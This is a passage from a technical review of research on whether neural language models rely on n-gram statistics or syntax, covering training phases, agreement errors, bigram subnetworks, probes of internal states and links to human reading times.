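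The correlations with longer n-gram models also peaked early and then declined. After a certain point, the bigram model matched the network more closely than the other n-gram models did. But initially, two simple models that ignored word order matched it better than any of these n-gram models. One used all the preceding words, and the other used only the last five. The n-gram models later overtook both. The network thus seems to have learned which words tend to appear near each other before it learned much about their exact order.

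In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained transformers on an artificial grammar. These networks also learned relatively local dependencies later, after the most abstract, global statistics, and they overgeneralised from the beginning. The study examined internal representations rather than predictions, and an artificial grammar may not have the very uneven word frequencies of English, so the two findings may not conflict. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every network learns every language from short sequences to long ones.

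Scores on some BLiMP test sets started high and then fell in Choshen and colleagues' experiment. In one of these sets, a model can get every pair right by always preferring pronouns such as "she" to reflexives such as "herself". In another, it can do so by preferring "not ever" to "probably ever". Early in training, a network can score well on these sets through such n-gram preferences, then lose points as other factors begin to affect its predictions. A falling score therefore doesn't always mean that the network is getting worse at grammar.

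### Three phases in three architectures

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), tested how general the progression is. They analysed 1,418 model instances, counting every checkpoint of every training run. These included Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and two sizes of GPT-2. The researchers also trained 18 networks of their own, six each of three architectures:

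- Pythia's transformer design
- RWKV, a modern recurrent network
- Mamba, a state-space model, which carries a compressed state forward from token to token

The researchers tested the network on about 78,000 English sentences that were not in the training data. In each sentence, they picked one word, the fifth or later, and recorded the probability that the network assigned to it. They estimated n-gram probabilities for n from 1 to 5 with a simple form of back-off, which multiplies the estimate by 0.4 each time it has to shorten the context.

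In the invented corpus, "keys to the cabinet" never occurs, but "is" follows "to the cabinet" with probability 0.20. The 5-gram estimate for "is" after "keys to the cabinet" is therefore 0.4 × 0.20, or 0.08. These estimates don't sum to one over all words, but they work about as well as properly smoothed probabilities when the corpus is very large.

In every kind of model, the correlations with n-grams peaked in order of n-gram length, shortest first. The correlations with shorter n-grams fell at the same time, and they fell further in larger models.

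Because common words also tend to have high 5-gram probabilities, simple correlations cannot separate the two influences. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen therefore fitted a regression at each checkpoint:

log P_network(w) = a + b₁ × log P_unigram(w) + b₂ × log P_5-gram(w) + b₃ × similarity

Similarity measures how close the word's meaning is to that of the words before it, using vectors from a separate program. With all the variables on the same scale, each coefficient shows how strongly the network's probabilities vary with one factor when the other two stay the same. The coefficients went through three phases:

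| Phase | Word frequency (b₁) | 5-gram probability (b₂) | Similarity (b₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rises sharply to its peak | dips slightly below zero | rises |
| 2 | falls | rises sharply | may dip briefly |
| 3 | levels off | levels off | levels off |

The three factors explained the most variance (R²) in the networks' log-probabilities at the peak of the frequency effect, between 86% and 98% depending on the model. This share then fell sharply, levelling off in models with fewer than about half a billion parameters and falling further in the largest ones. It was below 50% only in the first steps of training, up to step 128 in the smallest model and step 32 in most others.

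Larger models ended up with a smaller frequency coefficient and a larger 5-gram coefficient than smaller ones. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen suggest that small models may have to rely more on short n-grams because they have less capacity. During the third phase, the largest Pythia models began to outperform the smaller ones on standard benchmarks. The three factors explained less and less of the largest models' predictions during this phase, so these models had probably begun to use more complex information.

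Model size did not have a consistent effect on timing. Larger Pythia models went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger GPT-2 model went through them later than the smaller one.

### What the regression can show

Nguyen could pick a different n-gram rule for every prediction, but this regression has only four adjustable numbers for about 78,000 words, and it fits held-out words almost equally well. The match therefore does not come from choosing rules after seeing the predictions. The match also hardly changed when the researchers took the n-gram counts from a corpus that the network had not trained on, so it does not depend on the particular sequences in one training set.

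R² measures how well the three factors account for which words get high probabilities and which get low ones, so an R² of 0.5 does not mean that half of a network's predictions come from n-grams. Even a model with perfect syntax would give a substantial R², for the same reason that it would often make the same predictions as an n-gram model. Because the regression covers all kinds of words, a network could get much better at grammatical agreement without changing the fit much, just as it could without changing perplexity much.

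The frequency coefficient stays positive late in training, even though the regression includes 5-gram probability. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen take this to mean that networks still give common words too much weight. But the 5-gram estimates are noisy, since many come from a handful of occurrences. Word frequency helps correct such estimates, which is why interpolated n-gram models include it. An ideal model's probabilities could therefore also show a positive frequency coefficient, so this result alone does not establish a bias.

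### Agreement errors that appear and then fade

Michaelov and Arnett, in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025), applied the same idea to subject-verb agreement. They used five sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs of each. Some test sentences had the subject next to the verb, as in "The athlete knows", and others had a prepositional phrase in between, as in "The athletes near the bike know". They separated the results by whether each noun was singular or plural, instead of reporting only average accuracy.

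At first, the networks tended to predict whichever verb form was more common. In the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, "is" occurs about 2.1 billion times and "are" about 0.8 billion, so the networks nearly always predicted "is". For the other verbs, the plural form is more common because it is also the bare form, as in "to know". "Know" occurs about 12 times as often as "knows", and the networks tended to predict "know".

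Between about steps 128 and 512, accuracy for the verb "be" changed sharply in several kinds of sentence. The networks began to choose "are" after plural nouns, including in sentences like "The athletes near the bikes are". Their accuracy fell on sentences like "The athlete near the bikes is", because "bikes" led them to choose "are". Accuracy then improved on every kind of sentence.

The table shows what each strategy would score for "be" if a network followed it perfectly. The percentages follow from the rules and are not measurements.

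| Sentence | More frequent form | Agree with adjacent noun | Agree with subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The athlete **is** | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The athletes **are** | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| The athlete near the bike **is** | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The athlete near the bikes **is** | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| The athletes near the bike **are** | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| The athletes near the bikes **are** | 0% | 100% | 100% |
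| **Average of all six** | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| **Average of the last four** | 50% | 50% | 100% |

In the four sentences with a prepositional phrase, a network could switch completely from relying on word frequency to relying on the adjacent noun without any change in its average score. Judging by the average, it would seem to have learned nothing, even though it had started getting one kind of sentence right and another wrong. The actual averages rose little, and sometimes fell, until around steps 256 to 512, but scores for individual kinds of sentence had often begun to change earlier.

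Results for individual verbs support the idea that frequency drives the first stage. The initial preference for "stimulate" over "stimulates" was much weaker than the equivalent preference for other verbs. "Stimulate" is only about 2.2 times as common in the Pile as "stimulates", the smallest ratio among the 15 verbs other than "be". Results for some verbs varied between training runs, and the smaller models were less stable.

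### Why verbs with two tokens lag

Pythia's tokeniser splits some singular verbs, such as "admires", into two tokens but represents their plural forms as one. Accuracy on these verbs went through the same stages, but generally later, and with a smaller drop.

Michaelov and Arnett explain the delay by the distance between the noun and the token that must agree with it. A one-token verb comes right after the noun, so bigram statistics are enough to match the two. In a two-token verb, the second token marks the verb as singular, and the noun is two tokens before it, so the network needs at least trigram statistics. If networks learn bigrams before trigrams, agreement with the adjacent noun should appear later for two-token verbs.

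The results also depend on how researchers score words that span more than one token. A two-token word's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In an untrained network with 50,000 equally likely tokens, the plural "admire" (one token) has a probability of 1 in 50,000, and the singular "admires" (two tokens) has a probability of 1 in 2.5 billion. The plural therefore starts out far more probable, regardless of how often each form appears in the corpus. Michaelov and Arnett also tried averaging the log-probabilities of a word's tokens, but this overcorrected, and the singular always scored higher after the early stages of training. The second token of a word is usually easy to predict from the first, so it raises the average.

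### Why "n-gram-like" may be too strict

Michaelov and Arnett leave open whether these networks behave strictly like n-gram models or gradually become able to use longer contexts more generally. Either would produce the same sequence of errors. A bigram model predicts "are" after "bikes" because "are" often follows "bikes". A network with a general category of plural nouns could make the same prediction after a plural noun that never preceded "are" in its training data. The noun next to the verb in these sentences is also the nearest noun, so the errors also fit the linear rule "agree with the nearest noun".

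Comparing "cabinet" with "drawer", two singular nouns that are followed by "is" at different rates, would help separate these explanations. Michaelov and Arnett describe their work as exploratory and tested only English sentences with prepositional phrases.

### Early bigrams and lasting errors

If networks pass through a bigram stage, misleading bigrams might leave errors that later training doesn't remove. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) propose this as the Bigram Hypothesis in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*. They trained a transformer of Meta's OPT design on 100 million words and tracked its results on BLiMP. In 34 of BLiMP's 67 sets, the model favoured the grammatical sentences both early and late in training. In 9 it began with the wrong preference and later corrected it, and in 24 it kept the wrong preference.

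One of their examples compares the grammatical "Patrick is irritating to talk to" with the ungrammatical "Patrick is about to talk to". In a large corpus of American English, "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does. A bigram model would therefore strongly prefer the ungrammatical sentence, whose error appears only at the end, where "talk to" lacks an object.

Manna and colleagues left out sets where the preference was weak or the sentences were poorly matched. Among the remaining sets, they judged that bigrams predicted the network's preference in 12 of the 14 with lasting errors and in all 30 that the network got right throughout. But they based these judgments on inspecting the sentences and checking some corpus counts, and had not yet run a bigram model on the pairs.

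Confirming their judgments with a bigram model would not show that the early stage caused the later errors. The network may simply have continued to rely on bigrams because 100 million words was too little training text to change that. It favoured "that" over "who" both in the BLiMP sets where "that" is correct and in those where the gap makes it wrong, as it would if it always preferred the more common sequence. Researchers could test whether the early stage causes the errors by removing the misleading bigrams from only the early training text. If it does, the network should make fewer errors even when the later text is unchanged.

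### A stage or a lasting component

The training histories are consistent with two explanations. Networks may stop using n-gram prediction as they learn better methods, or they may retain the n-gram statistics while later learning adds to them and sometimes overrides them.

The first reading is right that the predictions move away from unigram and bigram probabilities, especially in large models. But a network can move away from a bigram model's predictions and still use bigrams. Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet", bigram statistics favour "is" by 20 to 1, while information about the subject favours "are" by 200 to 1. A network that multiplies these odds favours "are" by 10 to 1. After "The keys to the cabinets", where the bigrams might favour "are" by 20 to 1, it favours "are" by 4,000 to 1. The network gets both sentences right, and its prediction for the first is far from the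 bigram model's, but the adjacent noun still changes the odds by a factor of 400.

Some evidence from trained networks supports the second reading. Wang and colleagues found that a simple linear model could still recover unigram log-probabilities from Pythia's internal activity after Pythia's predictions had moved away from them. They caution that this does not prove the network uses the information. Other researchers found small subnetworks for bigram prediction that persist through training, though they become less distinct.

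Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, have more direct evidence, but only for word frequency. They found that one direction in the output layer of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models approximately encodes the frequencies of tokens, and that Pythia models learn it within the first few thousand steps. A model's prediction then divides into two parts:

P(w | context) ∝ P_unigram(w)^λ × L(w)

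L(w) is the context's contribution, and λ is the weight given to frequency. "Is" is about 2.5 times as common as "are" in the Pile. Frequency alone would therefore favour "is" by about 2.5 to 1 with λ = 1, by about 1.6 to 1 with λ = 0.5, and not at all with λ = 0.

When the researchers tracked λ in Llama models reading Wikipedia passages, it started high and fell as the text continued. It stayed high in a small Llama model when they shuffled the tokens, so the fall came from useful context and not just more text. Larger models generally had lower values, and in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 λ became negative, which makes common words less likely. Reducing λ in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved its accuracy on school mathematics problems, and increasing it reduced accuracy. A frequency component that networks learn early can therefore still affect a finished model's answers,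 most strongly when the context gives little guidance.

The evidence on agreement is mixed. Wick and colleagues' penalty on trigram predictions reduced an LSTM's attractor errors but changed little in GPT-2, so trigram statistics had probably still been strongly influencing the LSTM but not GPT-2. The Pythia agreement results don't show whether the neighbouring noun's influence disappears during training or the subject's influence merely outgrows it, because they record which verb form was more probable at each checkpoint but not by how much. Comparing the margins after "cabinet" and "cabinets" would show which of these happens.

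## Evidence from inside the network

The training histories do not show whether a network that has moved away from bigram predictions still uses bigrams. Researchers who have a model's weights can also look inside the network by reading, changing or deleting the numbers it computes with. They have found evidence of components that handle n-grams and of components that handle syntax.

### How a transformer can implement an n-gram model

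A transformer represents each token in its context as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and updates these vectors layer by layer. Each layer has an attention step, in which one or more attention heads bring in information from other positions. A head scores every position up to the current one for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average:

output = Σ over positions j of weight(j) × value(j)

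Here value(j) is a vector that the head derives from the token at position j. After attention, a feed-forward block (MLP) processes each position separately. Both steps add their results to each position's existing vector, and the last token's final vector determines the next token's probabilities.

*Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (Svete and Cotterell, 2024) proves that a transformer can reproduce any n-gram model exactly. For a 4-gram model, three attention heads in a single layer are enough. After "The keys to the cabinet", one head puts all its weight on "to", another on "the" and the third on "cabinet". The network then has the whole three-token context and can look up the probabilities for the next token.

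The same 4-gram model fits into three layers with one head each. Every layer copies information from the previous position, so the context builds up one token at a time. Even one head in one layer is enough if the processing after it is more complicated. Svete and Cotterell conclude that there is no standard way to tell from individual components whether a transformer has learned an n-gram model. A head that always attends to the previous token doesn't prove that it has, since a network that groups words into phrases also needs information about which words are adjacent.

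The proof concerns what transformers can represent, not what they learn. It assumes that a head can ignore most positions, whereas heads in ordinary transformers give every position some weight. The final vector in the three-head version also needs an entry for every possible context, which means 2.5 billion entries for a trigram model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. A trained network has to compress this information, perhaps by treating similar contexts alike, as Pereira's word classes do.

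### Counting bigrams within the context

A network can also use n-gram statistics from the text it is reading. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences of two or three symbols. They generated each sequence from a different, randomly chosen set of bigram probabilities, so the network could not memorise the probabilities and had to estimate them from the sequence.

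Suppose the sequence so far is A B A A B B A. The earlier A's came before B twice and before A once. The best estimate for the next symbol is

P(j after i) = (times j has followed i + 1) / (times anything has followed i + number of symbols)

which gives B a probability of 3/5. This is add-one smoothing, which is ideal here because the researchers drew the probabilities uniformly at random. A network that only counted single symbols would favour A, which occurs four times to B's three.

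Two layers of attention can do this counting. In the first layer, each symbol attends to the one before it and records what it was. In the second layer, the final A attends to every symbol whose record says "A", which here means B, A and B. Averaging these gives B two-thirds of the weight. The trained networks had almost exactly these attention patterns, and networks with only one layer never learned to count bigrams. (One layer is enough for Svete and Cotterell's n-gram models because their probabilities are fixed in advance.)

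The networks started with uniform predictions, then used symbol frequencies, and then switched rapidly to bigrams. Networks with three heads in each layer went on to use trigrams. Language models come to match the n-grams of their training corpus in a similar order.

Edelman and colleagues also tested whether the frequency stage helps. When they trained networks on sequences in which symbol frequencies were uninformative, the networks learned to count bigrams much faster, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. Relying on symbol frequencies had apparently slowed their learning. Manna and colleagues proposed something similar for language models, but the small networks Edelman and colleagues trained were only delayed and eventually stopped making the early errors.

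Larger language models have comparable components, called induction heads, which raise the probability of tokens that followed the current token earlier in the text. If "the cabinet is locked" appeared earlier in a document, such a head could raise the probability of "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", regardless of the n-gram counts in the training corpus. Comparing the model's predictions with corpus n-grams would miss this influence.

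### Neurons that detect particular words

Some neurons in trained language models respond to particular tokens or short sequences. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) examined feed-forward neurons in Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These neurons output either zero or a positive number, so it is clear when one is active.

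They counted a neuron as a token detector if it met three conditions on more than 5 million tokens of text:

- One to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations.
- It was active at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appeared.
- The tokens that passed this second test together still accounted for at least 95% of its activations.

The largest model had 5,351 such neurons in the first half of its layers. Most responded to variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". Each layer covered at most about 1,500 tokens, but different layers covered different tokens, more than 10,000 in total. Results for bigrams and trigrams were similar, and the gap between large and small models was even wider.

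An active neuron adds a fixed pattern to the token's vector, in proportion to its activation. Voita and colleagues compared these patterns with the model's vocabulary to see which next tokens they made more or less likely. The "weather" neuron makes "patterns" and "conditions" more likely, much as a bigram table would, and makes "weather" itself less likely. Over 80% of the token detectors make the tokens that activate them less likely. This seems to help the model stop representing the current word and start representing the next one.

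We would expect to find these detectors in a network that stores bigrams, but a network that uses syntax also has to identify the current word. The researchers did not delete the neurons to see which predictions changed. Their findings also depend on details of the network's design. The 350-million-parameter model, which applies normalisation after each block instead of before it, did not show the same pattern of neurons that respond to only a few tokens.

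### Bigram subnetworks

Instead of examining neurons one at a time, Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for any set of parameters that could make bigram predictions without the rest of the network. They froze the trained network and gave each parameter a mask value between 0 and 1, which determined how much of that parameter to keep. They then adjusted the mask to minimise

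loss = mismatch with the bigram probabilities + λ × (average mask value)

A higher λ increases the penalty for keeping parameters. The search gradually pushed the mask values towards 0 or 1 until each parameter was either in the subnetwork or out of it. The mask did not apply to the normalisation parameters or the embeddings, which convert tokens to vectors and final vectors to predictions.

The search succeeded in every GPT-2 and Pythia model tested. The table shows how strongly surprisal correlated with a bigram model's surprisal, where 1 is perfect.

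| Model | Whole network | Best subnetwork |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.737 | 0.961 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.650 | 0.983 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.987 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.624 | 0.979 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.583 | 0.986 |

The correlation stopped improving once the subnetwork had about 10 million parameters, regardless of the size of the full network. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings were enough for a correlation of 0.959. The first layer's feed-forward block held the largest share of the subnetwork's parameters, and by the end of training about 18% were in attention.

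That location fits what happens in the full networks, where the first layer sharply changes the vectors from representing the current token to representing something closer to the next one. The bigram subnetworks reproduced much of this change, while random subnetworks of the same size and layout reproduced far less of it.

The subnetworks also lasted throughout training. In Pythia 1B, they matched bigrams best around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the whole network had come closest to bigram predictions. They later became harder to isolate. For subnetworks with 500,000 parameters, the estimated correlation fell from 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at the end of training. Chang and Bergen suggest that the network may have reused some of these parameters for more complex predictions.

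Choosing the mask is a kind of training, so a successful search does not prove that the network makes bigram predictions this way. The researchers even found subnetworks with high bigram correlations in untrained networks, particularly when they inserted trained embeddings. They therefore also tested what happened when they removed only the subnetwork.

Removing the bigram subnetwork made the network's predictions drastically worse, while removing a random subnetwork of the same size and layout had almost no effect. Removing a slightly larger subnetwork, selected to imitate the full model as closely as possible, did about as much damage as removing the bigram subnetwork. In Pythia 1B, this larger subnetwork contained 38% of the bigram subnetwork's parameters, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance.

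Without the subnetwork that can produce bigram predictions, the models repeated one frequent token. Its parameters are therefore essential to the network, but this does not show that bigrams decide the network's choice of verb. A network that repeats one token cannot get agreement right by any method, so its errors would not show whether it had relied on the word pair "cabinet is" or on the verb's subject.

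### Units that respond to grammatical errors

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for syntactic components in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. A unit is one of the numbers in the vector that each layer passes on. For each of BLiMP's 67 sets of sentence pairs, they compared every unit's activity at the end of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and selected the 1% of units with the highest scores for that difference.

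To check that the selection was reliable, the researchers repeated it on separate halves of each set. The two selections shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the set. When they used only grammatical sentences and arbitrarily labelled half of them ungrammatical, the overlap was about 1%, as expected by chance.

A correlation between units' activity and grammaticality does not show that the network uses those units, because a unit could be more active after plural subjects even if no later layer used it. If setting the unit to zero makes "is" more probable than "are" after "The keys", the unit was affecting the verb prediction. Removal is therefore stronger evidence of what a network uses, but its effect needs to be compared with that of removing random units, because deleting any part of a network may do some damage.

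Removing the selected units lowered accuracy on new pairs from the same set by an average of 7.6 percentage points across the seven models, compared with 1.7 for random units. Accuracy fell by 20.9 points in Gemma and 12.7 in Mistral, but by an average of 3.9 in the other five, including 0.8 in DeepSeek. A model with a small drop may still use the units, since other parts of the network may do the same job.

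On average, two sets on subject-verb agreement had 40% of their selected units in common. Different types of agreement, such as subject-verb and determiner-noun, shared 15% to 23%, compared with 6% to 8% between agreement and other phenomena. No unit in any model was selected for all 67 sets, so the study found no general-purpose syntax units.

Some of the shared units may respond to changes in wording rather than to grammar. As a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. The units that responded to these changes overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. That is only slightly below the lowest overlap between types of agreement, and higher than the overlap between agreement and other syntactic phenomena.

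The units could also reflect n-gram statistics. In "Carl cures that horses", the ungrammatical pair "that horses" is also rare. A network that carried information about the rare pair to the end of the sentence would have units that separate the grammatical and ungrammatical versions, and removing them would lower accuracy. Such units should respond in the opposite way to sentences like "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", where the ungrammatical version has the more common local word pairs. Units that respond the same way to both kinds of sentence would be much better evidence of syntax, but the averages for subject-verb agreement combine the two kinds.

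Comparisons across languages at least show that some agreement units do not depend on specific word sequences. In Gemma, agreement units for Russian and English overlapped by 10% on average, although the two languages share hardly any words. The overlap between Chinese and English was 2%. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax tended to share more units for subject-verb agreement. Units that respond to unlikely word pairs in general could also be shared across languages, but that would not obviously explain why languages with similar syntax share more agreement units.

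### Reading sentence trees from internal states

A probe is a small model that researchers train to extract a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal vectors. The structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019, extracts a tree of links between words. In "The mouse by the cat moves", "moves" links directly to its subject, "mouse", and "cat" links to "mouse". "Cat" is therefore two links from "moves", although the two words are adjacent in the sentence.

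The probe learns a matrix B that transforms the words' vectors, h, so that

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

The probe then builds a tree by connecting the words closest by this measure. Its score is the share of correct links it recovers. Such probes recover many of the links in ordinary sentences, and researchers have often taken this as evidence that language models represent syntax.

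If networks used these trees to choose grammatical sentences, models with more accurate trees should do better on grammar tests. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this with three kinds of syntax probe on 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters. None of the probes' scores significantly predicted a model's overall accuracy on BLiMP, and the best predictor accounted for only about 5% of the variance between models.

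Among the individual groups of phenomena, only agreement of words such as "herself" was significantly related to tree scores. Even this may be a coincidence, because a control probe trained to recover how similar words were in meaning, without using syntax, also significantly predicted accuracy on one group, irregular verb forms such as "broke" and "broken".

The researchers also checked whether the probe found the most important link in a sentence, such as the one between subject and verb. On three of four difficult test sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only 40% to 60% of pairs for most models. If each were right half the time, independently of the other, their results would match on 50% of pairs.

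These results do not show that the networks lack syntax, because the networks may store it in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or use only part of the tree. Agarwal and colleagues did not alter the internal states to see whether the models' choices changed. But their findings mean that a good probe score is not enough to conclude that a model uses trees to choose the grammatical sentence.

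### Probes and the nearest noun

Part of the problem may be that the probes rely on a local shortcut. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained structural probes on one layer each of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, then tested them on 80,000 generated sentences. The probes' accuracy on the subject-verb link fell by about 40 percentage points when adverbs put the two words three positions apart, even though the adverbs added no competing noun.

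A noun next to the verb caused further errors. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", the probes tended to link the verb to both "mouse" and "cat", and produced more wrong trees than correct ones. This could explain some of the mismatches Agarwal and colleagues found, since BLiMP's hardest agreement sets have a distracting noun before the verb. A model could choose the right verb while the probe links it to the wrong noun.

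The probes also did worse when the two nouns had the same number, as in "the mouse by the cat", than when they differed, as in "the mouse by the cats". Agreement tests usually have the opposite result. The probe is applied after the verb has appeared, and "moves" can agree with "mouse" or "cat" but not with "cats". The network's internal states thus seem to contain information about number that helps the probe link the verb to the right noun.

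Word predictability had little effect on the probes' accuracy on natural text. This is evidence against the idea that the probes only recover links between words that the model predicts will occur together. But Diego-Simón and colleagues measured predictability by the language model's surprisal given the whole preceding context, so they did not directly test the influence of bigram frequency. The probes also recovered links far more accurately than a method based on word distance alone.

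We can't tell from these errors whether the language models are also misled by the nearest noun. Most links in the probes' training sentences connect adjacent words, so the probes themselves could have learned to favor nearby words. The researchers also suggest that the models may represent syntax nonlinearly or represent some of it incorrectly.

### A direction for grammaticality

Another kind of probe tests whether a model's internal state separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, without trying to recover a tree. In Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, the probe is just the difference between two averages:

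θ = average vector of grammatical sentences − average vector of ungrammatical sentences

The probe classifies a new sentence as grammatical if its vector x points in the same general direction as θ, that is, if θ · x is above zero. A probe this simple has little capacity to learn a complicated rule of its own.

They tested 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, using sentences from LI-Adger to calculate θ and BLiMP to test it. A probe counted as successful on a BLiMP set if it did better than probes with shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least five percentage points. The smallest Pythia model's probe succeeded on 13% of the sets, and the largest Qwen3 model's probe succeeded on 94%.

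This result bears on Leivada and colleagues' demand for a threshold between good and bad sentences. No threshold on probability can work in general, but a threshold on the internal state classifies individual sentences better than chance. It is still far from reliable, since probes for the five most successful models averaged only about 67% accuracy on English sentences in a later experiment. When the researchers instead compared the two sentences in each pair, the probe did worse than sentence probability in small models but slightly better in some large ones.

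The probes might have detected improbable sentences rather than ungrammatical ones, so Li and Kim calculated θ again from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. This should have sharply reduced the accuracy of a probe that relied on probability, but average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. Making the test sentences implausible also had little effect, and probes built from examples of one grammatical phenomenon often worked on others. In some models, especially Llama, English probes also worked well on other languages.

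This is good evidence that the internal states contain more than the probability of the whole sentence, but it does not rule out local statistics as the explanation. A sentence made of common words can have a high overall probability and still contain one very unlikely word pair, such as "that horses". The same direction could then reflect unlikely pairs across many grammatical phenomena. Attractor sentences, in which the ungrammatical version has the more common pair, would test this better.

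Li and Kim did not connect θ to any representation of phrases or test whether moving a sentence along θ changes the model's predictions. How a network comes to represent a sentence as grammatical remains unknown.

### How both could affect one prediction

GPT-2 and Pythia models contain parameters that can make bigram predictions on their own, and their internal states distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. GPT-2 XL also has units that affect its grammar scores. These networks therefore seem to contain both local statistics and some form of grammatical information, though the latter need not come from phrase structure.

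Researchers can also look for two competing rules in one transformer by pruning it, which means removing parts of the network. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) describes such a search for a structural rule and a linear rule for forming questions. A subnetwork with the structural rule should get nearly every question right, including those where the two rules disagree. A subnetwork with the linear rule should do equally well on familiar kinds of questions but get all the questions where the rules disagree wrong. Finding both subnetworks would show that the network contains both rules, but not which one produced a particular question.

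To find that out, researchers would have to measure how much each component changes a prediction. The imaginary network described earlier multiplies the odds from bigrams by the odds from the subject. The table shows which verb it would favour, and by how much, if we could remove either source of information cleanly.

| Sentence beginning | Both sources | Without bigrams | Without the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
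| The keys to the cabinets | "are", 4,000 to 1 | "are", 200 to 1 | "are", 20 to 1 |
| The keys to the cabinet | "are", 10 to 1 | "are", 200 to 1 | "is", 20 to 1 |

After "cabinets", the subject and the bigrams both affect the odds of the right verb. Accuracy doesn't capture this, because the network still gets the verb right when we remove either one. After "cabinet", the subject determines the network's choice, and removing the bigrams raises the odds of the right verb.

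The existing removal experiments do not provide these numbers. Chang and Bergen measured prediction error on ordinary web text, and Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured the percentage of correct choices. In real networks, the two sources may also share parameters or affect each other, so their contributions may not simply multiply. A useful measurement would have to change the bigram information about "cabinet" without destroying the network's ability to use "keys".

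## Where local statistics help and where they mislead

The imaginary network that multiplied bigram odds by information about the subject got both cabinet sentences right, so using local statistics does not by itself cause errors. It mostly helps in ordinary text, and people seem to do it too.

### Reading times

People read unexpected words more slowly. In 2003, researchers found that readers pass more quickly over words with a high bigram probability, and surprisals from neural language models later predicted reading times too. At first, better models predicted reading times more accurately, but as transformers became very good at predicting text, their surprisals matched people's reading times less well.

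Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading times mostly reflect short n-grams, which the best models' predictions no longer closely follow. They first tested plain n-gram models, using counts from six corpora of tens of billions to trillions of tokens. The reading times came from the Provo Corpus, which contains eye-tracking data from 470 people reading 55 passages. Single-word and bigram surprisal correlated best with reading time, and from trigrams onwards the correlation fell with each increase in n. Larger corpora did not weaken the single-word and bigram correlations, so more training text does not by itself make predictions less like human reading.

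They then tested three families of transformers, using checkpoints from throughout training. For each checkpoint, they calculated how strongly the model's surprisal correlated with n-gram surprisal and with reading time. The table shows how closely these two correlations rose and fell together, where 1 is perfect. Reading time here is first-pass time, from when the eyes first land on a word until they first leave it. GECO is a second dataset, in which 14 people read a novel.

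| | Provo, single words | Provo, bigrams | Provo, trigrams | GECO, single words | GECO, bigrams | GECO, trigrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.743 | 0.993 | 0.952 | 0.377 | 0.967 | 0.957 |
| Open GPT-2 | 0.772 | 0.989 | 0.918 | 0.643 | 0.974 | 0.945 |
| Gemstone | 0.980 | 0.986 | 0.959 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.970 |

A value of 0.993 means that Pythia models predict reading times best at about the point in training when they most resemble a bigram model, not that bigrams explain nearly all of the variation in reading time. Anything else that peaks at the same point would also get a high value. The plain n-gram results make a coincidence less likely, because they involve no training history.

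Michaelov and Levy's explanation is that readers have too little time for anything more elaborate. The first pass over a word usually takes less than 250 milliseconds. An eye movement takes up to about 40 milliseconds, and planning one takes at least 110. At 250 milliseconds per word, a reader must start planning the movement away from a word about 430 milliseconds after landing on the previous one (250 + 40 + 250 − 110). The brain is then still producing its N400 response to the previous word. This response occurs 300 to 500 milliseconds after a word appears, and researchers associate it with activating the word's representation. Responses linked to fitting the word into the sentence come later. So a reader's expectations must sometimes rest on an incomplete analysis of the sentence, and an n-gram prediction requires only that the reader has identified the last few words.

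This argument is based on timing, since the experiments did not record brain activity. Michaelov and Levy do not claim that people read with n-grams alone. Distant words also affect reading, and stronger language models better predict some other measures of how people process language. At their best, the transformers also matched reading times slightly better than the plain n-grams did, perhaps because they smooth the counts better or also capture which words are related in meaning.

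People know the syntax of their language, but their reading times on ordinary text look much like the output of a bigram model. So if a language model's behavior on ordinary text also looks like a bigram model's, that is not evidence that it does not know syntax.

### Drafting text with bigrams

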